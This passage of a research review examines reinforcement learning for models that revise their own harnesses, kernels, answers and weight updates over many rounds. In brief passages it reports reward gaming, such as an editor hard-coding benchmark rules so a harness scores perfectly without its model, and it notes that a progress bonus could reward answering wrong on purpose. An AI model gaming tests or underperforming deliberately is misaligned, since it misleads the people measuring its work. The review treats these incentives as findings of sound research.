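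The question-answering loop, by contrast, moves to the best of eight revisions even if all eight are worse than the current harness. The harness ended up worse than the initial one on HotpotQA and MuSiQue with the untrained editor, but improved on every benchmark with either trained editor.

Choosing among eight revisions still hides many failures, but training also made failures less common. On five unseen Reasoning Gym families, 38% of the untrained editor's revisions failed to run or scored zero, compared with 8% after training on single revisions. With one revision per round, a five-round loop would lose about two rounds on average to such failures with the untrained editor, and fewer than one with the trained editor.

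### Ten rounds against 80 fresh starts

*Learning to Self-Evolve* did not establish whether rewrites build on one another or the search just benefits from many attempts. Zhang and colleagues come close to answering this for harnesses by comparing ten rounds of eight revisions with 80 separate revisions of the initial harness, all written by the same editor. The table shows the single-revision editor's scores on MuSiQue.

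| Harness | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Initial harness | 0.14 |
| Average of 80 separate revisions | 0.15 |
| Expected best of eight separate revisions | 0.21 |
| Best of 80 separate revisions | 0.24 |
| After ten rounds, average of four loops | 0.27 |

Comparing 0.15 with 0.27 exaggerates the benefit of working in sequence, because the 0.15 involves no selection and each loop selects ten times. The best of the 80 separate revisions is a stricter comparison. Zhang and colleagues picked it using the test scores, which gives the separate revisions an advantage that no real system would have. The loops still did better on average, and the same was true on 2WikiMultihopQA and for both trained editors.

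The lead over the best of 80 on MuSiQue is only about nine questions out of 299, though choosing the best of 80 by test score should have narrowed it. An average revision of the initial harness barely helps on this benchmark, but ten rounds of revision nearly double the score. Evaluating only single revisions would have missed most of what this editor can do.

Zhang and colleagues matched the number of revisions but not the total compute or the feedback. The separate revisions all relied on four reports about the initial harness, while each loop got a new report every round. A revised harness can also use more compute on each question, since the initial one searches twice and the limit is 12 searches and 12 solver calls. Some learned revisions add a third search, or search again when a draft answer doesn't appear in the retrieved passages.

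Such gains can come partly from extra compute and overfitting. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the original harness the same inference budget as the evolved one, for instance by running it several times and taking a majority vote. They also disabled any shortcuts they found in the evolved harness. In 21 settings with significant gains, extra compute explained 14% of the gain on average and overfitting explained 54%. One harness for a household simulation reached a perfect score without calling its language model, because the editor had written rules for that benchmark into the code.

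Those gains were measured on the questions that guided the search, so the overfitting figure doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' held-out scores. But held-out questions from the same benchmark can share its quirks, and using them doesn't equalize compute.

Results with equal budgets are mixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that repeated harness revision did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, than simple ways of using more compute. But it beat a search baseline by 80% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. These results have little effect on the comparison between Zhang and colleagues' two question-answering editors, since both worked under the same limits.

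### The role of the initial program

Most of the improvement in Reasoning Gym came in the first round. On the reformatted development questions, the single-revision editor raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.69 in one round and to only 0.74 after four more. In question answering, the first revision accounted for between a third and two thirds of the gain over ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the initial harness explains the difference. In Reasoning Gym, it calls the solver once, so the obvious addition is a loop in which the solver writes Python code, runs it and reads the result before answering. Of 40 revisions they inspected on unseen families, 31 had this structure. Once the loop is in place, the next improvement is much harder to find. When the prompt asked the editor to also add specialized helper programs, the helpers often contained a correct algorithm, but the surrounding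 code parsed the question incorrectly or failed to pass on the result.

A fixed harness that gives the solver up to five turns with Python, and is the same for every family, shows how much that one change helps. It scored 0.66 on 27 families, while the single-revision editor's first revisions averaged 0.60. If the loop had started from this harness, the starting score would already have included much of the first-round gain.

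The initial question-answering harness already has several working parts that can be improved separately. A common revision lets the final call read the retrieved passages instead of summaries, which may omit a fact needed for the answer. Other revisions add another search or change when the harness searches again. None of these changes makes the others unnecessary, so they can accumulate over many rounds.

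The later Reasoning Gym rounds also had less room for improvement and fewer attempts. By round five, seven of the 24 reformatted families had development scores of 0.95 or more, and another five had never improved on the initial harness's score. With one attempt per round and a rule that accepts only improvements, a loop can easily go five rounds without a change. The question-answering loop had eight attempts per round and twice as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the contrast to the initial harness alone because of these differences. Starting the Reasoning Gym loop from the fixed Python harness would directly test the initial harness's effect.

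Supervised training led to more gradual progress. The supervised editor's average on the same questions rose from 0.38 to 0.54 in the first round and reached 0.72 by the fifth, close to the single-revision editor's 0.74. Reinforcement learning on single revisions therefore mostly made the gain come sooner, which matters a lot to someone who can run only one revision but much less to someone who can run five.

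Untrained editors can also make their biggest change first. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) used text embeddings to compare successive versions of a harness written as a prompt. Similarity was 0.82 between the original and the first revision, and 0.97 to 0.99 between later consecutive versions. These figures show only that the later edits were smaller, since small changes in wording can still have large effects.

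### Harness-R1 and JIT-Agent

Two related systems also train a model to write harnesses and reward it for how well the harnesses work, but neither compares single revisions with revision sequences.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained a 9-billion-parameter editor to patch the harness of an agent that shops online, does simulated household tasks and queries databases. The editor reads a summary of the agent's failures on a batch of tasks and writes one patch. The agent then repeats the whole batch, including the tasks it had solved, and the reward is the change in its average score. A patch that fails to load gets 0, the same as leaving the harness alone. Subtracting the old score matters here because it gives a patch that makes the agent worse a negative reward, which ranks it below one that fails to load.

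The patches raised the agent's average success rate from 44.3% to 53.6%. An editor with only supervised training reached 46.4%, and the best of six larger untrained models reached 48.8%.

Since the reward comes from the same tasks that supplied the failures, an editor could be rewarded for patches that fit only those tasks. Shao and colleagues checked for this by showing the editor ten failures per benchmark and testing its patches on 1,270 other tasks. Success rose by 8.9 points, so the patches generalize within the benchmarks. But the editor never revises its own patch, in training or in testing, so the results don't measure how well it would perform over several rounds.

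*JIT-Agent* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than harness learning, trains a model to write a new harness for each task, starting from examples in an archive of earlier harnesses. The archive accepts a new harness only if it at least matches the best score so far and improves on the score, speed or cost. As the archive grows, the model starts from better examples, both during training and, in one mode of use, afterwards. But the reward for each harness still depends only on its own results, not on whether it helps the model write better ones later.

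The part of the reward for task performance is

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda \max(0,\, r_i - b),$$

where $r_i$ is the new harness's score, $b$ is the score of the best harness retrieved from the archive, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for beating it. The bonus favors risk. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1. A safe design that always scores 0.5 earns 0.5, while a risky one that scores 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability earns 0.4 or 0.7, or 0.55 on average. That suits an archive that can discard failures, whereas the plain improvement reward would treat the two designs as equal.

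With the new harnesses, average scores on nine benchmarks rose by 7.7 points for one solver and 8.8 for another, relative to each solver's default harness. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the growing archive.

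## Crediting early attempts for later results

In their revision sequences, Zhang and colleagues gave no revision credit for the results that followed it. A few other systems do pass credit back across rounds. The best documented is Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes GPU kernels. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) reward each kernel partly for the speed of the kernels that come after it. After eight rounds of refinement, Kevin's best kernels were faster than those of a model trained on single kernels, although Kevin had no such lead when both models wrote every kernel from scratch. Only Kevin had been trained to refine kernels, which weakens the result as evidence for passing credit across rounds.

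### How Kevin rewards a kernel

Each task gives the model a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for custom kernels that compute the same output faster. A correct kernel scores

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where the fraction is the speedup, and an incorrect one scores 0. In training, the model writes four kernels in a row. Before each new one it reads all the earlier kernels, their error messages or speedups, and a short summary of the reasoning behind each. Every kernel is a training sample of its own, with the reward

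$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} S_i.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives each kernel only its own score. Baronio and colleagues started with this greedy version and dropped it because it gave no credit to slow or broken kernels that led to fast ones. They also tried giving every kernel in a run the run's best score, which ignored what each one had contributed.

Baronio and colleagues describe one test run of seven kernels in detail. The table shows the reward each kernel would have received if the run had been a training sample. They also tried replacing the sum with the largest discounted score from the kernel's round onward, as in the last column.

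| Kernel | Speedup | Own score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Maximum, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 4.39 | 1.36 |
| 2 | did not compile | 0 | 0.76 | 3.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 4.73 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.47 | 4.78 | 1.49 |
| 5 | about 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.44 | 4.11 | 1.49 |
| 6 | about 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.38 | 3.27 | 1.78 |
| 7 | 1.93 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

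Kernel 3 is an example of a setback that led to a later improvement. It reordered the loops to make memory access more efficient, but this made the program slower. Kernel 4 tried the same idea again and got it right. Kernel 3's own score is lower than kernel 1's, but its reward is higher with either sum.

When whole scores are added up, a late kernel can get a smaller reward than earlier kernels that achieved less. Kernel 7 brought the largest speedup of the run, by letting the compiler unroll three loops, yet with $\gamma = 0.4$ its reward is smaller than those of kernels 5 and 6, which changed nothing measurable. With $\gamma = 0.8$ its reward is the smallest of all seven. This happens because no later kernels add to its reward. Baronio and colleagues compare each reward with the average over all rounds of all runs on a task, so last-round kernels are at a disadvantage. Since the disadvantage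 is much the same for all of them, it should mostly add noise, as the extra term did in EvoScale's reward. A separate average for each round would reduce this noise.

Baronio and colleagues tested sums and maxima with discounts of 0.4 and 0.8. The sum with 0.4 did worst in the first round but best over eight rounds. The maximum with 0.8 did better over fewer rounds.

With a discount of 0.4, a score three rounds ahead counts for only about 6% of its value. Edit B from the earlier example would still lose to edit A, even if both loops ran for four rounds and kept their second-round scores. A first kernel that fails completely gets as much credit as a safe one only if the three kernels after it score 2.6 times as high as the safe kernel and its successors. With a discount of 0.8, they would need to score only 1.5 times as high. Kevin's reward therefore gives credit for failures that lead to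 large speedups, and much less for small sacrifices that bring small gains.

### Comparison with training on single kernels

Baronio and colleagues trained a second copy of the same base model, QwQ-32B, to write one kernel per task without feedback. Its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. They suggest it learned to avoid risks. Many kernels needed only one syntax fix to work but received no reward, and the correct ones were rarely fast.

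The table compares the models on 100 unseen tasks. Each model writes 128 kernels per task. The table reports the speedup of the best kernel, averaged over tasks with failures counted as zero, and the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel.

| 128 kernels per task | Untrained | Trained on single kernels | Kevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All written from scratch | 0.42×, 54% | 0.70×, 73% | 0.65×, 76% |
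| 32 runs of four rounds | 0.47×, 52% | 0.81×, 79% | 1.02×, 83% |
| 16 runs of eight rounds | 0.53×, 57% | 0.85×, 82% | 1.10×, 82% |

The model trained on single kernels does improve with refinement it never practiced, from 0.70× to 0.85×. Kevin gains three times as much.

Kevin's lead comes from a minority of tasks. With eight rounds, both models beat PyTorch on 43 of the 100 tasks, but Kevin was at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on 20 tasks, compared with 16 for the other model. The lead also depends on picking the best of 16 runs. An average run reached 0.40 times PyTorch's speed with Kevin and 0.35 times with the other model.

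Both models were allowed the same number of kernels in testing, but Kevin had more in training. Kevin trained for 40 steps with 64 kernels per task in each step (16 runs of four), while the other model trained for 50 steps with 16 kernels per task. Over the whole of training, Kevin had 3.2 times as many kernels for each task in a batch. The extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the other model's reward had already leveled off, and raising Kevin's parallel training runs from 16 to 64 brought no significant gain in speed.

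Practice at revision is a more serious alternative explanation. The model trained on single kernels had never seen an earlier attempt or an error message in training. COBALT gives no credit across rounds, yet its results also show a small difference on the first program and a larger one after revision. So practice can produce this pattern by itself. To isolate the effect of credit, one would train on the same four-round runs with $\gamma = 0$. Baronio and colleagues rejected that version for the reason above but give no scores for it. Their tests of the discount show only that, with sums over eight rounds, less credit for later results worked better than more.

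There is also a principled case against crediting whole runs in this kind of task. *TL-GRPO*, which trains models for iterative optimization, optimizes round by round because the problem stays the same in every round and only the best result matters, not the total. The point about the best result is a good objection to Kevin's sum, which rewards four decent kernels as much as one excellent one, but not to taking the maximum. The point about the unchanging problem is close to μCode's recoverability argument and has the same gap, since kernel 4 might not have worked without the failure of kernel 3.

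### Combining credit for each round and for the whole run

Molecular design is another task in which a model revises something repeatedly and gets a score each time. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evolve*, give each revision two kinds of credit. The turn-level advantage uses the improvement over the starting molecule, and the trajectory-level advantage uses the total of these improvements over the run:

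$$u_t = R(c_t) - R(c_0), \qquad U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t.$$

The starting score is fixed, so $U$ equals the sum-of-scores objective minus a constant and also favors early gains. $U$ is 60 for the earlier loop with scores of 50, 70, 70 and 70, and 25 for the one with scores of 50, 40, 55 and 80. The first revision in the second loop therefore gets a negative turn-level signal and a weak trajectory-level one, even though that loop ends ten points higher. Credit for the whole run favors a temporary loss only if the loop is long enough or the objective puts enough weight on the end.

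In a later version, Li and colleagues combine the progress of each edit with the run's cumulative result. On two molecular properties optimized individually, their method achieved 7.8 and 7.6 times GRPO's relative improvement. When the model had to optimize several properties at once, the method achieved 2.8 times the improvement of the best competing reinforcement learning method on familiar instructions and 3.6 times on new ones. One of the two individually optimized properties is LogP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. Adding carbon atoms can raise LogP a lot, so a large ratio for this property may overstate the gain in useful chemistry.

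These comparisons don't show that passing credit between rounds caused the gains. Li and colleagues argue against reinforcement learning that gives a whole run a single reward for its outcome. Scoring every round would make that signal less noisy even if no credit passed between rounds. The gains are therefore good evidence against rewarding only the outcome, but weak evidence against one-step training. *POLO* (2025), which has a similar design for the same field, reinforces successful runs as wholes and also learns from a ranking of the molecules within each run. It succeeded on 84% of single-property tasks with 500 evaluations, 2.3 times as often as its baselines, but this figure also measures the combined effect of both signals. VeRPO's experiments still come closest to separating the two.

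A system can also train for long loops without crediting early attempts for later results. *Teaching LLMs to Self-Evolve* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaEvolve, which builds its training examples from synthesized histories. Each example contains a current program, its score for correctness and efficiency, and a record of earlier attempts. The model writes a new program, and the reward comes from running tests on it. This looks closer to COBALT's one-step training on saved histories than to Kevin's training method. MetaEvolve beat the strongest baseline by 10 percentage points on coding tasks like those in its training data and by 24 points on less familiar ones. It also improved results by 46.9% on algorithm-design problems outside its training domain. These figures don't measure the effect of training alone, because the system also uses evolutionary search at test time.

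### Attempts that gather information

A one-step reward can't pay for exploration, because it treats an informative failure like any other. LaMer, the system whose training time Jiang and colleagues measured against that of independent attempts, addresses this for agents that get several tries at the same task. Let $g^{(n)}$ be the reward an agent earns in attempt $n$. Its actions in that attempt get credit for

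$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n} g^{(m)},$$

with $\gamma = 0.6$ by default. After a failed attempt, the agent also writes a reflection to guide the next one. The reflection has no result of its own, so LaMer trains it on the reward of the next attempt.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much exploring must improve later attempts to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent has two tries, and going straight for the goal succeeds 30% of the time on each. With $\gamma = 0.6$, this plan is worth $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or about 0.43. An agent that spends the first try exploring, with no chance of success, does better only if its second try then succeeds more than 71% of the time. Without discounting, the threshold would be 51%. With $\gamma = 0$, exploring first is always worse, however much the agent learns from it.

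In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model played MineSweeper, in which some cells hide mines. After failing, the agent restarts from the same position, so what it learned about the hidden cells is still useful. Models trained on independent attempts gained little from the extra tries. With one standard method, success rose from 48.8% on the first try to 51.6% within three. LaMer beat reinforcement learning by 14 points on this game and varied its moves more. It won by 11 points on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and by 19 on WebShop, a simulated store.

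*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to games against an unknown opponent. The agent plays three games of tic-tac-toe or a simple form of poker against one fixed strategy, without being told which. Winning the last game may depend on noticing a habit of the opponent's in the first two. The reward for each game is its result minus the previous game's result, and earlier games receive credit for later rewards with a discount of 0.6.

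This change from results to improvements matters more here than in GRPO on single revisions, because the differences no longer cancel once they are discounted. The table shows how much each of three results counts toward the first attempt's credit, ignoring the smaller discount within an attempt.

| Credit for the first attempt | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
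| LaMer | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Discounted improvements | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| MAGE's formula as printed | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.72 |

With discounted improvements, the first attempt's result loses most of its weight, so a failed first attempt reduces the agent's reward less. The last row differs because MAGE's printed formula adds the full returns of later attempts. The second attempt's return already includes the third result, so the third result counts twice. Yang and colleagues describe the final attempt as their objective, and that description would be exact without a discount. With a discount of 0.6, the shaping theorem's guarantee would require discounting the new result in each difference, which MAGE's reward does not do.

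The table below shows success rates in percent after the final attempt. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for multi-step tasks, is the stronger of the two methods that trained on independent attempts. All models started from Qwen3-4B, and the three in the table trained on 24 attempts per update.

| | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Simple poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
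| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Household tasks | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |

The best evidence for information gathering comes from tic-tac-toe, where the agent doesn't know its opponent and both methods that assign credit across attempts do far better than GiGPO. In poker, GiGPO and MAGE both reach the highest theoretically possible score.

Yang and colleagues also point to Sokoban, where MAGE's success rate rises from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3%, and interpret the low initial rate as strategic probing. This is hard to accept because Sokoban hides nothing from the player, so a failed attempt can reveal only a flaw in the agent's own plan. The measure also counts a puzzle as solved once any attempt succeeds, so the success rate can't fall with more attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 40.6% chance of success, would reach 79% if all puzzles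 were equally hard. MAGE's 5.4-point lead over GiGPO is better evidence because both models are scored the same way.

WebShop shows how much these results depend on the set-up. LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19 points in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but scored slightly below GRPO's 71.1% in Yang and colleagues' tests. One known difference is that Jiang and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning during training runs, while Yang and colleagues left it on.

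Yang and colleagues also ran a comparison that most one-step cases lack, keeping the sequences of three attempts and changing only the reward. One version rewarded improvements with credit across attempts, as in MAGE, another rewarded results with credit across attempts, as in LaMer, and the third rewarded each attempt for its own result alone. The third version improved from one attempt to the next but ended with lower average success than MAGE. This is direct evidence that an immediate reward loses some performance, though the third version differs from MAGE in both what it rewards and whether credit crosses attempts. The version with LaMer's reward, which differs from the third only in credit, reached 89.8% on household tasks but barely improved across attempts in WebShop. Credit across attempts seems to help, but not reliably with every form of reward.

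### Collapse to a good first answer

Training over several attempts can also produce a model that stops revising. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini models that answered a mathematics problem, were told to correct any error, and answered again. The prompt did not indicate whether the first answer was right.

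On training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to answer correctly the first time and then repeat itself. The second is easier to learn, and Kumar and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning tended to produce it. Repeating the answer does no harm on problems the model has practiced, but when the model gets a new problem wrong, it hasn't learned how to correct the mistake.

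Supervised training led to related problems. All figures in the table are percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

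In the last row, the second attempt neither fixed nor broke a single answer.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second answer and penalizes first answers that drift from the original model's. The model can't earn more by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. This stage resembles one-step training from states the model has reached. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

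After this training, the model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas the original model's were 11.2 points less accurate. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the model did on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. It also fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%. A model that never changed its answers would already improve on the original by 11.2 points, so the 4.4 points are a better measure of what the trained model learned about correction.

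A bonus for progress can teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose if both attempts receive the total reward. Suppose each right answer earns 1 and the bonus is $\alpha$ times the improvement. Two right answers then earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$, which is more whenever $\alpha$ is above 1.

Editors trained on single revisions can't collapse in this way, because the training examples supply the earlier attempt and the reward isn't applied to it. The risk is that these saved attempts differ from the ones the editors produce themselves. Kumar and colleagues saw this problem in supervised training on a fixed set of corrections. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first answers and much worse at correcting its own. COBALT's editors didn't have this problem with a closely related model's histories, perhaps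 because they also received test results.

Kevin's task gives the model less incentive to collapse, because a correct kernel can nearly always be made faster, whereas a second attempt can't improve on a correct answer to a mathematics problem. LaMer avoids part of the problem by ending the sequence as soon as an attempt succeeds, so the agent never gets a reward for repeating a success.

### Instability and the length of training runs

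Kevin's training soon became unstable. The model began to write repetitive nonsense, first in the last round of a run and then in earlier ones, until it collapsed. Baronio and colleagues found an early sign in how the model opened its reasoning. The base model always starts with "Okay" and a comma, but after about 40 steps the model in training began to use openings such as "Okay Amigos". These became more common about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared.

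The usual remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model, slowed learning and did not prevent the collapse. Much tighter limits on the size of each update, together with a change in how the loss accounts for response length, delayed the nonsensical output until step 100. The final run lasted 40 steps. It is unclear how much multi-round training contributed to the instability, since Baronio and colleagues note that heavily trained base models like theirs are easy to destabilize.

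More rounds also require more context and compute. The full reasoning from a few rounds would fill 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, more than the model could read, so Kevin keeps only summaries. Each training run took several days on eight GPUs, so Baronio and colleagues had to leave out experiments with different numbers of rounds. Those experiments would have shown whether credit over eight rounds teaches the model anything that credit over four does not.

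For now, systems that assign credit across rounds also train on short loops and run longer ones. Kevin trained on four rounds and ran for eight. In *ReVeal*, a model writes both a program and the tests to check it, and training assigns credit to each turn. The model trained on three turns and kept improving its programs for more than 20. Like the one-step editors, these models depend on later rounds resembling the ones they trained on, although they train on a few rounds instead of one.

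Search can optimize a complete loop without computing gradients through it. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), a coding agent improves a program by following a written skill, which guides what it tests, how it organizes the search and when it stops. A second agent revises the skill. Because a skill has no score of its own, this agent judges each version by the results of the full campaigns that used it. This preserves the trajectory objective without a rule for dividing credit among the rounds of a campaign. But evaluating a revised skill requires at least one complete campaign, and it is hard to tell from the outcome which instruction in the skill made the difference.

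## Whether updates accumulate when applied in sequence

Kevin's kernels and COBALT's programs each address one fixed problem, so a single score covers everything the loop is supposed to achieve. A loop that teaches a model one document after another is harder to score, because each update must also preserve what the model learned from earlier documents. SEAL trains a model to write the data for its own weight updates. One update raises accuracy on questions about a passage by about 14 points, but accuracy on earlier passages falls as more updates are applied. SEAL's reward doesn't measure accuracy on those earlier passages. It could do so while still scoring one update at a time, so one-step training doesn't make this failure unavoidable.

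### Self-edits and the two loops of SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls the text that controls an update a self-edit. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and writes a list of the passage's implications to train on. In an experiment with visual puzzles, the self-edit instead contains training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

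An inner loop applies the self-edit by fine-tuning the model on the passage and the implications using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines the reward.

An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the system tries each with three random seeds. It keeps the best of the five and fine-tunes the model to write similar ones. Two rounds take about 12 hours on two GPUs because every reward requires training and testing a model. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO and PPO but found them unstable.

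SEAL's outer loop discards the updated weights after scoring them. Every self-edit in training therefore starts from a model that has not learned any other passage, which makes SEAL a case of one-step training from the initial state.

| Data for the update | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
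| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In the right-hand column, the model trains on the data for all 200 passages in a single run rather than in sequence. SEAL still reaches 43.8%, so one model can evidently retain most of what it learns from the self-edits, at least when it trains on them all together.

On the puzzles, 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before training. The test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because a model could solve them with good settings. Each update started from the same model, so the test did not measure whether updates accumulate.

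### Applying the self-edits one after another

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a stream of eight passages. Each update started from the weights left by the previous one, and after each update they retested the model on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, though the model did not collapse completely. The individual scores have standard errors of about 2 to 4 points, so small differences between them mean little. They attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before, and note that their training does nothing to encourage retention.

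A longer sequence of updates did much more damage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta et al., 2026) applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row, using a closely related model. Accuracy on a passage averaged 13.7% right after the update on it, and accuracy on the earlier passages was 1.3% by the end of the sequence. A model that had never been updated scored 28.2%, so the updates had also destroyed much of the model's original knowledge.

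The weight updates caused the collapse. The self-edits could not have worsened along the way, because a frozen model had written all the implications in advance. Like the linear chain in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, the stream cannot return to an earlier, better version.

### How every update can earn a reward while the total falls

Suppose a model starts with 50% accuracy on each of three passages, and each update is rewarded for the improvement on its own passage.

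| | A | B | C | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | – |
| After the update on A | 70 | 50 | 50 | 170 | +20 |
| After the update on B | 40 | 70 | 50 | 160 | +20 |
| After the update on C | 25 | 35 | 70 | 130 | +20 |

The rewards add up to +60 even though the total has fallen by 20, because each reward uses a different test. If each reward were the change in the total, the rewards would be +20, −10 and −30, which add up to −20.

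Those corrected rewards are still one-step rewards. Training on them would teach the model to avoid the harmful updates on B and C, or to find less harmful ones, without assigning credit across rounds.

Assigning credit across rounds would help with a different problem, which is how well an update survives later ones. Suppose two self-edits both raise A to 70%, but the later update on B erases the gain from only one of them. When the model learns A, even a reward based on the total scores the two equally. Better scoring of the current round can't fix this failure of the independence assumption.

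### Rewards that include retention

SCoL, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, penalizes forgetting directly. The training text for each passage is fixed, and the model chooses up to ten of its 28 layers to update. If $a_s$ is the accuracy on passage $s$ after the current update and $b_s$ is the accuracy right after that passage's own update, the reward for update $t$ is

$$r_t = a_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}(b_s - a_s).$$

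The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of forgetting. With $\lambda = 0$, the reward ignores earlier passages, as SEAL's does.

| Percentage correct | Right after each update | Earlier passages, after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL, λ = 0 | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL, λ = 1 | 35.4 | 20.5 |

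Adding the forgetting term raised retention by 5.8 points, with a standard error of about 2. But a model that always updated its last ten layers, instead of learning which layers to update, retained just as much. SCoL's advantage over this rule is in learning new passages. After 100 updates, all the updated models answered fewer questions about earlier passages than the model that had never been updated.

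The penalty may be too weak. It averages the losses over earlier passages, so with $\lambda = 1$, gaining ten points on the hundredth passage makes up for losing ten points on each of the other 99. To keep the total score from falling, $\lambda$ would have to grow with the number of passages, reaching 99 at the hundredth.

SCoL's stated objective is the sum of rewards over the whole stream, but its training doesn't assign credit across updates. For each passage, the system tries ten choices of layers, compares their immediate rewards, and continues from the best. Training therefore includes weights that already contain earlier updates, but it doesn't reward the model for storing a passage where later updates won't overwrite it.

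This still allowed some transfer to longer streams. In a version for long documents, Wang and colleagues trained on streams of roughly 8 to 16 updates and tested on streams about twice as long. SCoL scored 37.0% on the longer streams, compared with 23.0% for ordinary sequential fine-tuning and 29.5% with no update. The test had only 20 long documents.

*CAMR* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes credit between updates. It trains a small policy to decide whether to train on an incoming fact and which earlier facts to repeat with it. The policy's reward is the improvement on the new fact plus the improvement on a sample of old ones, minus a penalty for training, plus discounted rewards from later updates. After 100,000 facts, CAMR's accuracy was above 92%. Repeating random earlier facts without a learned policy reached 89.1%, so most of the benefit probably comes from the repetition.

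### Replay, merging and limits on the weights

Mixing earlier material into each update is called replay. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that, in a sequence of six tasks, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first task after five more updates if half of the training material came from earlier tasks, compared with 19.3% without replay. However, the model learns less of each new task with replay. Each earlier sentence is also repeated less often as the number of earlier tasks grows, from about twelve times during the second task to about twice during the sixth.

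A system that no longer has the earlier data can use the model to recreate it. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a frozen copy of the model from before the update writes questions and answers about earlier tasks. Training on these question-answer pairs reduced performance losses on held-out tasks while keeping the gains on new ones, in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

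Other methods restrict how the weights can change. Zweiger and colleagues suggested null-space edits, which change weights only in directions that should leave stored knowledge unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a leading method of this kind, on their stream of facts.

| Accuracy in percent | After 3,000 facts | After 100,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| Fine-tuning all weights in sequence | 60.7 | 45.8 |
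| The same, with random replay | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Merging LoRA updates | 26.0 | 35.3 |

AlphaEdit initially outperforms random replay but falls far behind it by the end of the sequence. Even the knowledge it retains can be tied to a question's original wording. *ForgetBench* (2026) found that AlphaEdit retained edited facts better than other methods but did much worse when the questions were paraphrased. Merging LoRA updates avoids AlphaEdit's decline, but mostly because it learns so little.

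Replay doesn't always work either. When the updates used LoRA, as SEAL's do, accuracy with random replay fell from 68.7% to 41.6%. Replaying from the full history with LoRA reached 92.1%, but it requires more training as the stream grows.

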